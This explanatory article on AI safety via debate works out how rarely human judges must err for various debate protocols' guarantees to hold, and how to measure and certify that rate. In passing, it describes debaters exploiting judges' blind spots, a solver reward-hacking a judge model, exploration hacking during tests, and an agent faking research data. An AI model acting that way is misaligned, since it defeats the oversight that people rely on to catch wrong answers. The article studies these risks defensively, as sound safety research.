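# Estimating very small human judge error rates from finite experiments

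## Debate, the human judge and what counts as an error

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check in full. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a human judge decides which of them wins. Training rewards the winner, so if true claims are easier to defend to the judge than false ones, the systems should learn to give true answers. Computer scientists have since proved that the honest debater wins in several versions of the game, under stated conditions.

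Those theorems assume that the human judge answers small questions correctly, or almost always correctly. Real judges make mistakes, so anyone relying on such a theorem needs evidence that the mistakes are rare enough. A modest experiment can show that people are usually right. It is much harder to show that they are wrong less than once in a thousand times, and a small experiment can't show this even if nobody makes a mistake.

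### How a long argument shrinks to one question

In the 2018 game, which is zero-sum, both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

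Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. An AI system has written a large pull request (a proposed set of code changes). A human expert could fully review this one, but not every one the system produces in training. So a second AI system acts as the reviewer and claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding system defends its work by tracing through the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function, claiming that the library does not behave as the coding system says. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production environment runs a different version from the one documented.

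At this point the human judge can look up which version is running. That fact decides the whole debate because each side has made its case depend on it, so the judge doesn't need to understand the rest of the pull request.

The theory has a cleaner version of the same narrowing. Suppose two systems dispute the result of a computation with a million steps. One states the result at the end and at the halfway point, the other says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on the chosen half. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it. The possible lines of argument form a tree, so the small question at the end of a line is called a *leaf question*.

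This leverage makes debate attractive, but it also makes rare errors a concern. A judge who would get one step in a thousand wrong would misjudge about a thousand steps in a computation of a million. A dishonest system that knew which steps those were could put its false step at one of them.

### The judge in the theory

Theorists model the human judge as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question put to it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues used a fixed procedure that took a statement and returned true or false. They acknowledged that this made judges "limited but free of error", meaning that judges could work through only so much but were never wrong within that limit. They recognized that people do make errors, discussed the human tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits prior beliefs, and suggested remedies such as training judges or taking a majority vote of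 several.

Five years later, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) let the oracle's answers be random. Each answer is an independent draw, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews the research on caffeine and learning and has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The system states that a human rater would find such a flaw in a certain study with probability 3/4. If its opponent disputes this, human raters examine the study, and the first system wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

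In that model, the raters' own pattern of answers is the standard of truth, so the one rater in four who sees no flaw has not made an error. The model handles disagreement and wandering attention well, but it gives no protection when most raters share the same mistake, because the protocol will then faithfully reproduce it. The paper leaves open whether its results extend to an oracle that is wrong on some questions.

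That gap remains in newer work. The prover-estimator paper returns to an oracle with fixed answers and lists systematic human error among its unsolved problems. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) still uses the random oracle to settle the disputed claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees and proves that nobody can improve on it without further structural assumptions about the human judgments. Any such assumption would need support from data on people.

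*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which concerns one person checking one AI system, is the most explicit about where the error bounds come from. Its guarantees contain two for each round, one on how often a check passes a false claim and one on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone applying the guarantees has to supply both bounds for their own application.

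### Judgments and errors

A *judgment* is one decision by one judge on one leaf question, so ten people who answer the same question produce ten judgments. An *error* is a judgment that disagrees with the *answer key*, the reference answers the experimenters use for marking.

The answer key is easy to make for the library version, because someone can inspect the production system, but in other cases it is often hard to make. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on human judges, lists known true answers as the first requirement for a debate experiment. It also acknowledges that this requirement is awkward, because debate is meant for questions where no other source of truth exists.

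The same difficulty came up in the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), where Wei Dai asked how any experiment could verify an error rate without true answers to compare against. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which provide some evidence about the rate. This only partly answers the question, because it redefines an error as a disagreement with such a team's answer, which can also be wrong.

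The *error rate*, written *p*, is the probability that a judgment is wrong. More exactly, let *q(x)* be the chance that a judge drawn from the chosen population gets question *x* wrong, and let *μ(x)* be the share of all questions that *x* makes up. Then

*p* = the sum of *μ(x)* × *q(x)* over all questions *x*.

Different kinds of error can produce the same *p*. A *random error* varies between judgments of the same question, as when a tired judge misreads a line that the next judge reads correctly. A *systematic error* is one that most judges make on the same question. The table shows what happens in three imaginary question sets, each with an error rate of 10%, if five judges answer each question independently and the majority decides.

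| How the errors fall | One judge | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 10% chance of a wrong answer | 10% | 0.9% |
| One question in ten is always answered wrongly, the rest never | 10% | 10% |
| One question in six has a 60% chance of a wrong answer, the rest none | 10% | 11.4% |

Voting removes most of the random error in the top row and has no effect on the middle row. It makes the bottom row worse, because when the majority leans toward the wrong answer, adding voters makes that answer more likely to win. Irving concludes that a protocol can reduce noise by asking the same question more often, but needs to ask different questions to get around systematic error.

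Systematic errors arise easily. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which even the layperson who had taken part chose the lying debater, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as likely sources of systematic error. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue that confirmation bias is a likely source too.

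### Which judges, and which questions

The value of *p* depends on both *q* and *μ*, so an error rate is meaningful only for a specified set of judges and a specified distribution of questions.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that several commercial gender classifiers misclassified 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. The overall error rate of such a system depends mostly on how many people from each group were in the test.

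In debate, the debaters can influence which questions judges see. Suppose judges err on 0.1% of ordinary leaf questions and 20% of questions about software licences, and that licence questions make up 1% of a test set. The error rate on that set is about 0.3%. If trained debaters discover the weakness and steer half of all debates towards licences, the judges' error rate rises to about 10%, even though they are as careful as before.

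Irving therefore separates the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, which consists of the leaf questions that debates reach once the debaters have learned to play well. He warns that the induced questions could fall almost entirely within the small part of the natural distribution where people are wrong. A low error rate on natural questions would then be no useful evidence of safety. Experimenters can at least sample the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and collecting the questions at which they stop.

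A toy experiment in the 2018 paper shows something like this shift, though with a machine as the judge. Irving and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. When the pixels were random, its errors were spread fairly widely across the digits. When two debaters chose the pixels and one of them was lying, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, but the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, with a 5 easily passing for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that something similar will happen in AI-written research, because the mistakes that remain after optimisation will mostly be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

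The claim that "judges are wrong 0.5% of the time" is incomplete without details of the judges, their working conditions and the questions. A complete claim might be that professional software engineers, with ten minutes and access to the production configuration, are wrong on 0.5% of the leaf questions that a specific pair of trained debaters reaches when arguing about pull requests from a specific company. Published experiments tend to be narrow. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for instance, tested debate on 10 scientific and technological discoveries. Recruiting more participants would give a more precise estimate of how people judge those 10 topics, but it would not increase the number of topics.

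### Accuracy, estimate and certified bound

Suppose 100 judgments, each by a different judge on a different question, contain no errors. People might report this result in three ways, each with a different meaning.

The *observed accuracy* is 100%, and the observed error rate is 0%. This is a fact about those 100 judgments and about nothing else.

An *estimate with its uncertainty* is a claim about all the judgments that the same population would make on the same distribution of questions. The best single guess of the error rate from these data is still 0%, but a standard 95% interval runs from 0% to about 3.6%. An experiment of this size would show no errors 37% of the time if the true rate were 1%, and 13% of the time if it were 2%.

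A *certified upper bound* addresses the narrower question of whether the error rate is low enough. To *certify* the rate is to obtain an *upper confidence bound* at or below a *target*, the largest error rate at which a given debate guarantee still holds. The bound is calculated by a method whose results fall below the true rate in at most a stated share of repeated experiments, here 5%. For 100 judgments without an error, the bound is about 3%, the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no errors. Rates up to about 3% therefore remain compatible with the data at 95% confidence. The bound is slightly lower than the upper end of the interval above because the interval divides its 5% allowance between two ends.

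Zero errors in 100 judgments is enough to certify the judges at a target error rate of 5%, but not at 1%. Since zero errors is the best possible result, 100 judgments are too few to certify any judges at 1%, and the failure to do so isn't evidence against these ones. An estimate equal to the target isn't enough either. Ten errors in 1,000 judgments give an estimate of exactly 1%, but the upper bound is about 1.7%.

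The target, derived from the guarantee that someone wants to use, comes first because it determines how large the experiment must be and because a target chosen after the results are in can be made to fit them. The experimenters then choose the questions, the judges and who writes the answer key, before they collect judgments and compute the bound. The 3% figure assumes independent judgments, but 100 judgments by five people on 20 questions carry less information than 100 independent ones, so the experimenters have to correct the bound for this dependence. They can then compare the corrected bound with the target, for the judges and questions that the test sampled.

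## Working out how small the error rate must be

A debate guarantee fails when a wrong judgment lets the dishonest side win. How rare these errors must be depends on how freely a debater can search for them and how much the judge's answer affects the outcome under the rules. The theorems on doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate don't give a target error rate for human judges, but they contain the quantities needed to calculate one.

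### One checked step out of many

In the simplest protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate paper, one AI system (the prover) writes out all *T* steps of a computation. The other (the challenger) names one step as faulty, and the judge checks only that step. If the judge makes no errors, the honest side always wins, because a correct computation has no faulty step to name and an incorrect one has at least one, which an honest challenger can find by running the computation itself.

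Suppose the judge errs at random on 1% of judgments, regardless of which step it is judging. Each debate contains one judgment, so the honest side loses 1% of debates, however many steps the argument has. Someone willing to lose 5% of debates can accept a 5% error rate, and can reduce that share by repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome.

The arithmetic changes if the question fixes the error. Let each step have a 1% chance, independently of the others, of being one that judges always get wrong. A dishonest challenger facing a correct computation now needs just one such step among the *T*. For *T* = 100, the chance that at least one exists is

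1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Judges who are right about 99% of steps could therefore give the wrong verdict in nearly two debates out of three. With 1,000 steps, the chance of a wrong verdict exceeds 99.99%. These figures assume that the challenger knows where judges go wrong, which is pessimistic for an untrained system. But this knowledge helps a system win debates, so training rewards it.

A dishonest prover has a slightly different task. It must put a false step where the judge will accept it and the final answer depends on it. This is harder to do in any one computation, but the prover can search through many false computations before presenting one, so the number of steps in the true computation doesn't limit its chances.

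For a tolerated risk *a*, the target error rate *p* is the solution to 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ = *a*, which is very close to *a*/*T*. With a tolerated risk of 5%, *p* can be about 0.05%, or one step in 2,000, for a computation of 100 steps, and about one in 20 million for a computation of a million steps. An error rate of *a*/*T* is low enough even if the errors cluster instead of being independent, because the chance of at least one error in *T* steps is never more than the sum of the chances of an error at each step.

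The division by *T* applies to an error rate averaged over all the steps of an argument. If experimenters measure the rate only on steps that trained challengers pick, the measurement already includes the search for weak spots, so the target is the tolerated risk itself.

### Limiting the error on every question

The main theorem in the same paper allows for judges who disagree and treats each answer as a random draw. A target is then a limit on how far real judges' answers may differ from those of ideal judges.

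Call the procedure that the debate stands in for *M*. In the caffeine example, *M* is the researcher's whole plan for reviewing the studies. Let δ be the largest gap, over all possible questions, between the probability that an ideal judge answers "yes" and the probability that a real judge does. If an ideal judge would be certain of the answer, the gap on that question is simply the real judges' error rate on it. The procedure is *K-Lipschitz* if, for any replacement of the judge and on any input,

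change in the probability that *M* returns "yes" < *K* × δ.

*K* measures how sensitive the procedure is to its judges. A procedure that picks one question at random from a long list and returns the answer has a *K* of about 1, because its result can't change by more than the answers do. A procedure that returns "yes" only if all 100 of its questions get a "yes" has a *K* of about 100. If the probability of a "yes" to each question falls from 100% to 99.9%, the probability that the procedure returns "yes" falls by nearly 10%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that *K* never has to grow faster than the number of steps, and that their protocol saves judges' time only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of that number.

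Their theorem assumes that with ideal answers *M* returns the right result more than 2/3 of the time. With real judges, that share remains above 2/3 − *K*δ. For the right result to keep its majority, so that repeating the procedure can still bring it out, it's enough that

*K*δ < 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, which means δ < 1/(6*K*).

The debate reduces this margin. The theorem guarantees the honest side a win with probability 3/5 instead of 2/3, because the debaters and the judge both work from estimated probabilities. This leaves a margin of 1/10 above one half, so the limit for the complete protocol is nearer 1/(10*K*). That allows an error rate of 10% if *K* = 1 and 0.1% if *K* = 100. Neither limit appears in the paper, but both follow from its definitions and proof.

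The 10% limit is harder to meet than it looks because it applies to every question separately. Suppose judges always get one question wrong, and that question makes up a millionth of all questions. Their average error rate *p* could then be one in a million, yet δ would be 1 and the theorem would give no guarantee. Experimenters can estimate the average error rate from a sample of questions. But they can't rule out a much higher rate on some unsampled question unless they also assume something about how questions resemble one another, for instance that judges err about equally often on all questions of one kind.

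The Lipschitz condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a high δ doesn't prove that the result is wrong. In the procedure that picks one question at random from a list of 1,000, a single misjudged question would change the result by only 0.1%. Someone who knows the structure of a particular procedure may be able to replace the limit on every question with a limit on some weighted average, but the general theorem doesn't provide one.

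When the challenger disputes a probability that the prover has stated, the protocol also requires judges to answer the disputed question *r* times. This number is easy to confuse with the size of an experiment, but the two are separate. The prover loses if the share of "yes" answers differs from the stated probability by 1/(4*d*) or more, where *d* is 150*K*, rounded up. For *K* = 1, the threshold is 1/600, so if the stated probability is 3/4, the share must fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%.

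Such precision takes a very large number of judgments. The paper sets

*r* = 192 *d*² log 100,

where the proof shows that log means the natural logarithm. For *K* = 1 this comes to 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 20 million judgments of one question in one debate. For *K* = 10 it is about 2 billion. A sharper textbook inequality (Hoeffding's) would give the same precision with about 3.3 million for *K* = 1, which is still out of reach for human judges.

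Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They tell readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version, whose constants differ from the printed ones. The figure of 20 million is therefore a guide to the scale and shouldn't be used to set a budget. Collecting that many judgments would only measure precisely how judges answer and wouldn't reduce δ, because even 20 million people can make the same mistake.

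### What a wrong judgment costs in prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is shorter than doubly-efficient debate, which requires the prover to write out every step of its argument. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover chooses a subclaim to pursue, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. After *d* levels they reach a leaf question, and the human judge's answer decides whether the estimator's last probability was too high or too low.

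The guarantee for an honest prover depends on a property called *ρ-stability*. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The breakdown is ρ-stable if the conclusion drawn from those answers is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and the claim is that a majority do. To overturn that majority, someone has to flip a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If they pick these at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being flipped, but the majority is certain to be lost. The conclusion is therefore four times as likely to be wrong as any single favourable study, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true is more fragile. Ten separate 1% chances of error can add up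 to 10%, so ρ = 10.

This definition comes from the July 2026 version. An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem that has since been corrected. Anyone who calculated a target from the preprint should redo the calculation.

Stability matters to the judge's error rate because it affects how large the rewards must be. An estimator that starts with a false probability can move towards the truth in small steps, and stability limits how much it can hide at each level. The protocol multiplies the available reward by ρ at each level down, so that the estimator loses more when it is caught than it gained before. The opening reward, which the prover collects when its answer agrees with a random draw from the estimator's first probability, is only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, while the reward at the leaf is up to 1.

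Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, on almost all inputs where the stability condition holds and the prover knows the answers to its own subclaims. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, this bound is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096. A wrong judgment at the leaf changes the payoff by 1, so one mistake can cancel the guaranteed gain from 4,096 debates.

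The paper assumes error-free judges, but a simple sufficient condition follows from its reward rule. If the judge errs with probability *e* at the leaf, the honest prover's expected payoff falls by at most *e*. It remains positive if

*e* < 1/ρᵈ⁺¹,

which is 1/4096, or about 0.024%, for ρ = 4 and *d* = 5. The condition isn't necessary, because the rules also allow the prover to accept the estimator's last probability as roughly correct, and a prover that foresees a mistake by the judge could protect itself in this way.

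Even if honesty has a positive payoff, training may not produce correct answers, because a dishonest prover might get an equally high payoff. The paper's second theorem addresses this by considering a prover trained until it can gain almost nothing by changing its strategy, when the estimator adapts to each change. Such a prover answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions incorrectly, where ε now measures how far training and the problem itself fall short of the ideal conditions.

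The same proof shows what happens with a fallible judge. Errors at rate *e* can lower the honest prover's payoff by *e* and raise a dishonest prover's payoff by *e*, which narrows the gap between them by 2*e*. Since the whole gap is only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, the bound on the share of wrong answers rises from 5ε to

5ε + 2*e*ρᵈ⁺¹.

At *e* = 1/4096 the added term is 2, or 200% of all questions, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything about correctness. To keep the added term to at most 5 percentage points, *e* can be no more than 0.05/8,192, about six in a million. The rate has to hold both on the leaf questions that the trained prover reaches and on those that an honest prover would reach against its strongest opponent. Experimenters can collect the first kind from their trained systems, but they may have no honest prover to collect the second kind from.

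Even the weaker limit becomes very strict for long arguments. For any computation of *T* steps, the claim that all the steps are correct can be split into two claims about half the steps each, and so on down to single steps. Each claim depends on both of its halves, so ρ = 2, and the depth *d* is the number of halvings, log₂ *T*. The limit 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ is therefore 1/(2*T*). For a million steps, this is about one in two million, so the target again depends on the argument's length, as it did in the simplest protocol.

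Shallower and more redundant arguments avoid this problem. At depth 5, reducing ρ from 4 to 2 relaxes both limits by a factor of 64. Training is very unlikely to reduce human judges' error rate by that much, so if a target seems impossible, it is better to look first for a more robust way to break down the argument.

### How much the judge has to read

Some theoretical results suggest that debate needs very little human effort, but this does not mean that the judge's errors matter less. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. They prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, about 20 bits are enough for an input of a million bits.

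In one of their protocols, the prover writes down the value of every gate in a logic circuit, and the challenger names one gate that it says is wrong. If the circuit has a million gates, 20 of the 23 bits the judge reads identify that gate, and the other three give its output and two inputs.

The model assumes that the judge reads every bit correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse judges who choose at random which bits to inspect, but these judges make no reading errors either, and the paper lists questions about human values as an open problem. If a person misread each of the 23 bits at random with probability *e*, the chance of any misreading would be at most 23*e*, so an *e* of about 0.2% would keep the risk within 5%. But if people consistently misjudged certain gates, a dishonest challenger could search a million gates for one of them, and the target error rate would again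 be one in 20 million, because having the judge read fewer bits doesn't make those gates harder to find.

### Starting from the harm to be prevented

The tolerated risk of 5% used so far is arbitrary. In a real application, it should depend on how much damage a wrong answer can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue this. A *safety case* gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular system will not cause unacceptable harm where it is used. The system here is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking data.

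The sketch's argument can be used to set a target. It assumes that effective sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions, *Z*, and that debate training keeps the share of bad actions low enough to make *Z* of them unlikely before the agent's environment is reset. The sketch gives no numbers, so these are invented. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets, *Z* is 10, and the company accepts a 5% chance of sabotage. By Markov's inequality, the chance of at least 10 bad actions is no more than the expected number of bad actions divided by 10. So the chance is at most 5% if, on average, no more than 0.05% of actions are bad. The inequality holds even if the actions aren't independent, which is important because the agent might coordinate them.

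The company then has to translate 0.05% of actions into an error rate for judges. Suppose it trains the agent through prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, treats each action as an answer in a debate, and reserves half of the 0.05% for mistakes at the leaves. The term 2*e*ρᵈ⁺¹ must then be at most 0.025%, so *e* can be at most about three in 100 million. The limit is this low because the agent must almost never act badly and the protocol can amplify each human error by a factor of more than 8,000.

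Buhl and colleagues don't try to work out what level of systematic error is "low enough", which they name as an unsolved challenge. They also expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

Their sketch requires two bounds on systematic error. Human judgments must be close enough to reality, and since an AI model simulates the human judges during training, its verdicts must be close enough to theirs. The two errors can add up. If a protocol tolerates a 0.05% error rate on leaf questions and the simulated judge departs from human judgment on 0.03% of them, human judges can be wrong on at most 0.02%. A company that measures only the human judges and compares their error rate with the full 0.05% leaves out the simulation error.

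Buhl and colleagues suggest gathering evidence about the human judges through trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where experimenters can check the answers. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to fields without checkable answers. In those fields, experimenters could look for known biases but would miss any that nobody has thought of.

They set random errors aside because these should average out over training. That is reasonable for a game in which the honest side only has to win more often than it loses, but less clearly so for prover-estimator debate. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, a random error rate of 1% at the leaf can lower an honest prover's payoff by about 40 times the amount it is guaranteed. Averaging over many debates removes the scatter in that loss, but the average loss remains. Using several judges per leaf question could reduce the random error before the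 reward is given, so a target error rate for this protocol should state whether it applies to one judge or to a panel.

### Choosing a tolerance and changing the game to fit

Another approach is to fix a tolerable error rate in advance and redesign the debate so that its guarantee still holds for error rates up to that level. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving does this for the case that the doubly-efficient debate paper left open, where the judge is wrong on some questions. He assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

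He proposes a rule called *Bob rejection*. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a classifier that marks some questions for rejection. Whenever the human judge answers a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes. The only restriction is that the classifier may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any ε-fraction of the questions.

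The rule protects against false claims because an honest Bob can mark the questions that judges get wrong and supply the right answers. If the judges' real error rate is at most ε, he has enough rejections to cover all of them. But the rule also makes an honest Alice's task harder, because a dishonest Bob can use his rejections on questions that the judges would have answered correctly, while the judges' own mistakes remain. Her argument may therefore have to withstand errors on up to a fraction 2ε of the questions.

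The target for human judges is then ε, with no division by the length of the argument. The difficulty is now knowing which true statements Alice can still defend. In the comments, Wei Dai gave a pessimistic analogy. Suppose the statement is that a certain computer program eventually stops, and the judge can tell whether any given program stops. The questions that bear on this one program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could reject them all and stay within his allowance. An honest Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without the judge. The analogy requires Bob to choose his classifier after seeing the statement under debate, and Dai asked whether he does. In the more detailed protocol that Irving sketches, the debate starts with the statement and Bob chooses his classifier afterwards.

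An ordinary argument of 100 steps has the same problem. If those steps make up less than ε of μ, Bob can reject all of them. Alice needs to be able to draw support from so many different questions that no small set of them is decisive. This requirement is stronger than ρ-stability, which concerns errors in the subclaims of one argument rather than in a fraction of all the questions anyone might ask.

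Dai objected that no experiment can verify ε without known answers. Irving gave two replies. One was to compare the judges with better-resourced teams, which he said also requires knowing μ. The other was to choose ε based on whether the system remains useful. Developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, such as AI safety research, and then reduce it slightly. Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing".

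Finding the largest ε at which a system still works gives experimenters a target, but it doesn't answer Dai's objection, because it doesn't measure how often people are wrong. If a debate system remains useful when ε is 1%, experimenters have to show that the human error rate is below 1%. If it stops being useful at 0.01%, the protocol can't give them an easier target. In either case, they still need an answer key to measure the human rate.

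Bob's part of the scheme is easier to check. To enforce Bob's restriction, Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob from early in the debate and asking it, afresh each time, whether it would reject a given question. Anyone can then draw questions from μ and count the rejections. This check needs neither human judges nor an answer key, so it can run on millions of questions. It confirms that Bob keeps to the allowance, but the experiment with people has to test whether the judges do.

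### Targets by protocol

The table lists the largest error rate that each requirement permits. The figures are calculated from the published theorems, and the theorists do not recommend any of these values. For doubly-efficient debate, the table uses the stricter limit, 1/(10*K*). An error rate of 0.1% would meet some of these limits and exceed others by a factor of more than 10,000, so a claim that judges are "99.9% accurate" can't support a debate guarantee unless it specifies the protocol, the parameters and the set of questions.

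| Protocol and requirement | Parameters | Where the limit applies | Largest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checked step, random errors, at most 5% of debates lost | any *T* | each judgment | 5% |
| One checked step, errors fixed by the question, at most 5% of debates lost | *T* = 100 | average over all steps | 0.05% |
| The same | *T* = 1,000,000 | average over all steps | 0.000005% |
| Doubly-efficient debate, right result more likely than not | *K* = 1 | every question | 10% |
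| The same | *K* = 10 | every question | 1% |
| The same | *K* = 100 | every question | 0.1% |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest payoff stays positive | ρ = 2, *d* = 5 | leaf questions reached | 1.6% |
| The same | ρ = 4, *d* = 5 | leaf questions reached | 0.024% |
| Prover-estimator debate, leaf errors add at most 5 percentage points of wrong answers | ρ = 2, *d* = 5 | leaf questions reached | 0.04% |
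| The same | ρ = 4, *d* = 5 | leaf questions reached | 0.0006% |
| Debate with Bob rejection | ε fixed in advance | average over μ | ε |

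## Choosing the questions, the judges and the answer key

After setting a target error rate, experimenters have to choose questions and judges that match the intended use, and obtain an answer key. When the target is below 0.1%, their own mistakes, such as a slightly faulty answer key or a lenient rule about missing answers, can shift the measured rate by more than the target.

### Taking questions from real debates

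Ordinary questions are plentiful and often have known answers, so experimenters may want to test judges on them. As Irving warns in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the result may not carry over to debates. Suppose trained debaters make some questions more frequent than they naturally are, but never by more than a factor of *C*. Then

error rate in debates ≤ *C* × error rate on natural questions.

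In the earlier example, debaters raised the share of software licence questions from 1% to half, so *C* was 50. An error rate of 0.3% on the test set could therefore mean a rate of up to 15% in debates. To certify a rate of 0.1% in debates this way, experimenters would need a natural error rate of 0.002%. They would also need a limit on *C*, which data on natural questions can't provide because *C* depends on the debaters. If debaters invent questions that never occur naturally, *C* has no limit.

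Alternatively, experimenters can sample the debates themselves. They draw starting questions at random from those the system will handle, run each debate to its end under the real rules, and give the judge the final leaf question with the same transcript, tools and time limit as in real use.

The debaters also have to be free to choose their arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters defended fixed statements written by the researchers. The paper acknowledges that its results therefore describe average cases rather than the worst claims an adversary could reach.

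Experimenters also have to keep the leaf questions whose answers are hardest to establish. If these make up 2% of the questions and judges get half of them wrong, discarding them hides one percentage point of error.

Retraining the debaters puts the result out of date, even if the judges stay the same. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker judge model, which they kept unchanged. When nobody criticised the solutions, the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate, because the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

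Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, but the researchers had to limit the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. The experiment shows that a judge can become less reliable without changing, although it doesn't measure human error rates. It also shows that the conditions under which a bound holds include details such as a word limit.

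This problem continues in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, because the system keeps training during deployment. Experimenters should record the debater version, the prompts and the debate rules, and repeat the test after each retraining. They can't use old results to make up for having too few new ones. With 20,000 error-free judgments on an old version and 10,000 on a new one, the pooled upper bound is 0.01%, but the bound for the new version alone is 0.03%.

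If training never stops, experimenters can check a random share of live leaf questions, so that the sample changes as the debaters do. But at 100 questions a day, collecting 30,000 takes 300 days, and the debaters keep changing during that time.

A debater could also hold back during the test. Buhl and colleagues discuss *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids a high-reward strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. If a debater avoids its most effective tricks, the test will contain easier leaf questions than the debater could produce. As one check, they suggest training one debater further while the other stays fixed, to see whether the fixed one starts to lose. Experimenters could add the leaf questions from these extra debates as a separate stress test. Buhl and colleagues treat reliable guarantees against exploration hacking as an unsolved problem.

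### Who counts as a judge

Recruitment, training, screening and pay determine which population the bound describes. The 507 human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* came from Prolific, a website for research participants. They spoke English as their first language, had an approval rate of 95% on the site and lacked expertise in the topics. A bound from such a group wouldn't apply to software engineers who settle 50 disputes a day. A bound from engineers who earned a bonus for each correct answer also wouldn't apply to engineers on a flat fee per judgment, who have a reason to hurry.

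Attention is another part of the working conditions. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. UK AISI's research agenda warns that people who audit AI systems may see work that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for rare failures. A test in which half the claims are false could keep judges more alert than they would be in real use.

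However, if a test matches the real mix of claims and only 1% of them are false, 30,000 judgments include just 300 on false claims. Even if all 300 are correct, this shows only that judges miss fewer than about 1% of false claims. Experimenters who need a tighter limit need a larger test.

Screening judges before the test is fine if real debates use the same screening. Dropping judges because of their errors in the test makes the bound invalid. Suppose 300 judges make 10 judgments each, and every judgment has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. About 15 judges will make at least one mistake. Dropping them leaves about 2,850 judgments with no errors, which gives an upper bound of about 0.1%. The true rate is still 0.5%, because the 15 judges were no more error-prone than the others.

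If some judges really are worse than others, experimenters can treat the first round as a screening test and start again with the remaining judges and new questions. The new bound applies to judges who have passed the screening.

### Where the answers come from

The most reliable answer keys come from procedures that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as running a program, checking a proof by machine or reading the version number from the production system. But people still have to write the questions and set up the checks, and they make mistakes even in technical fields. *SALUS* (2026) describes an audit of BIRD, a standard test of how well AI systems turn plain-language questions into database queries. The researchers drew 200 of its 1,534 tasks at random, reviewed them by hand and found errors in 68, or 34%. BIRD's maintainers later changed 21 of those 68 tasks.

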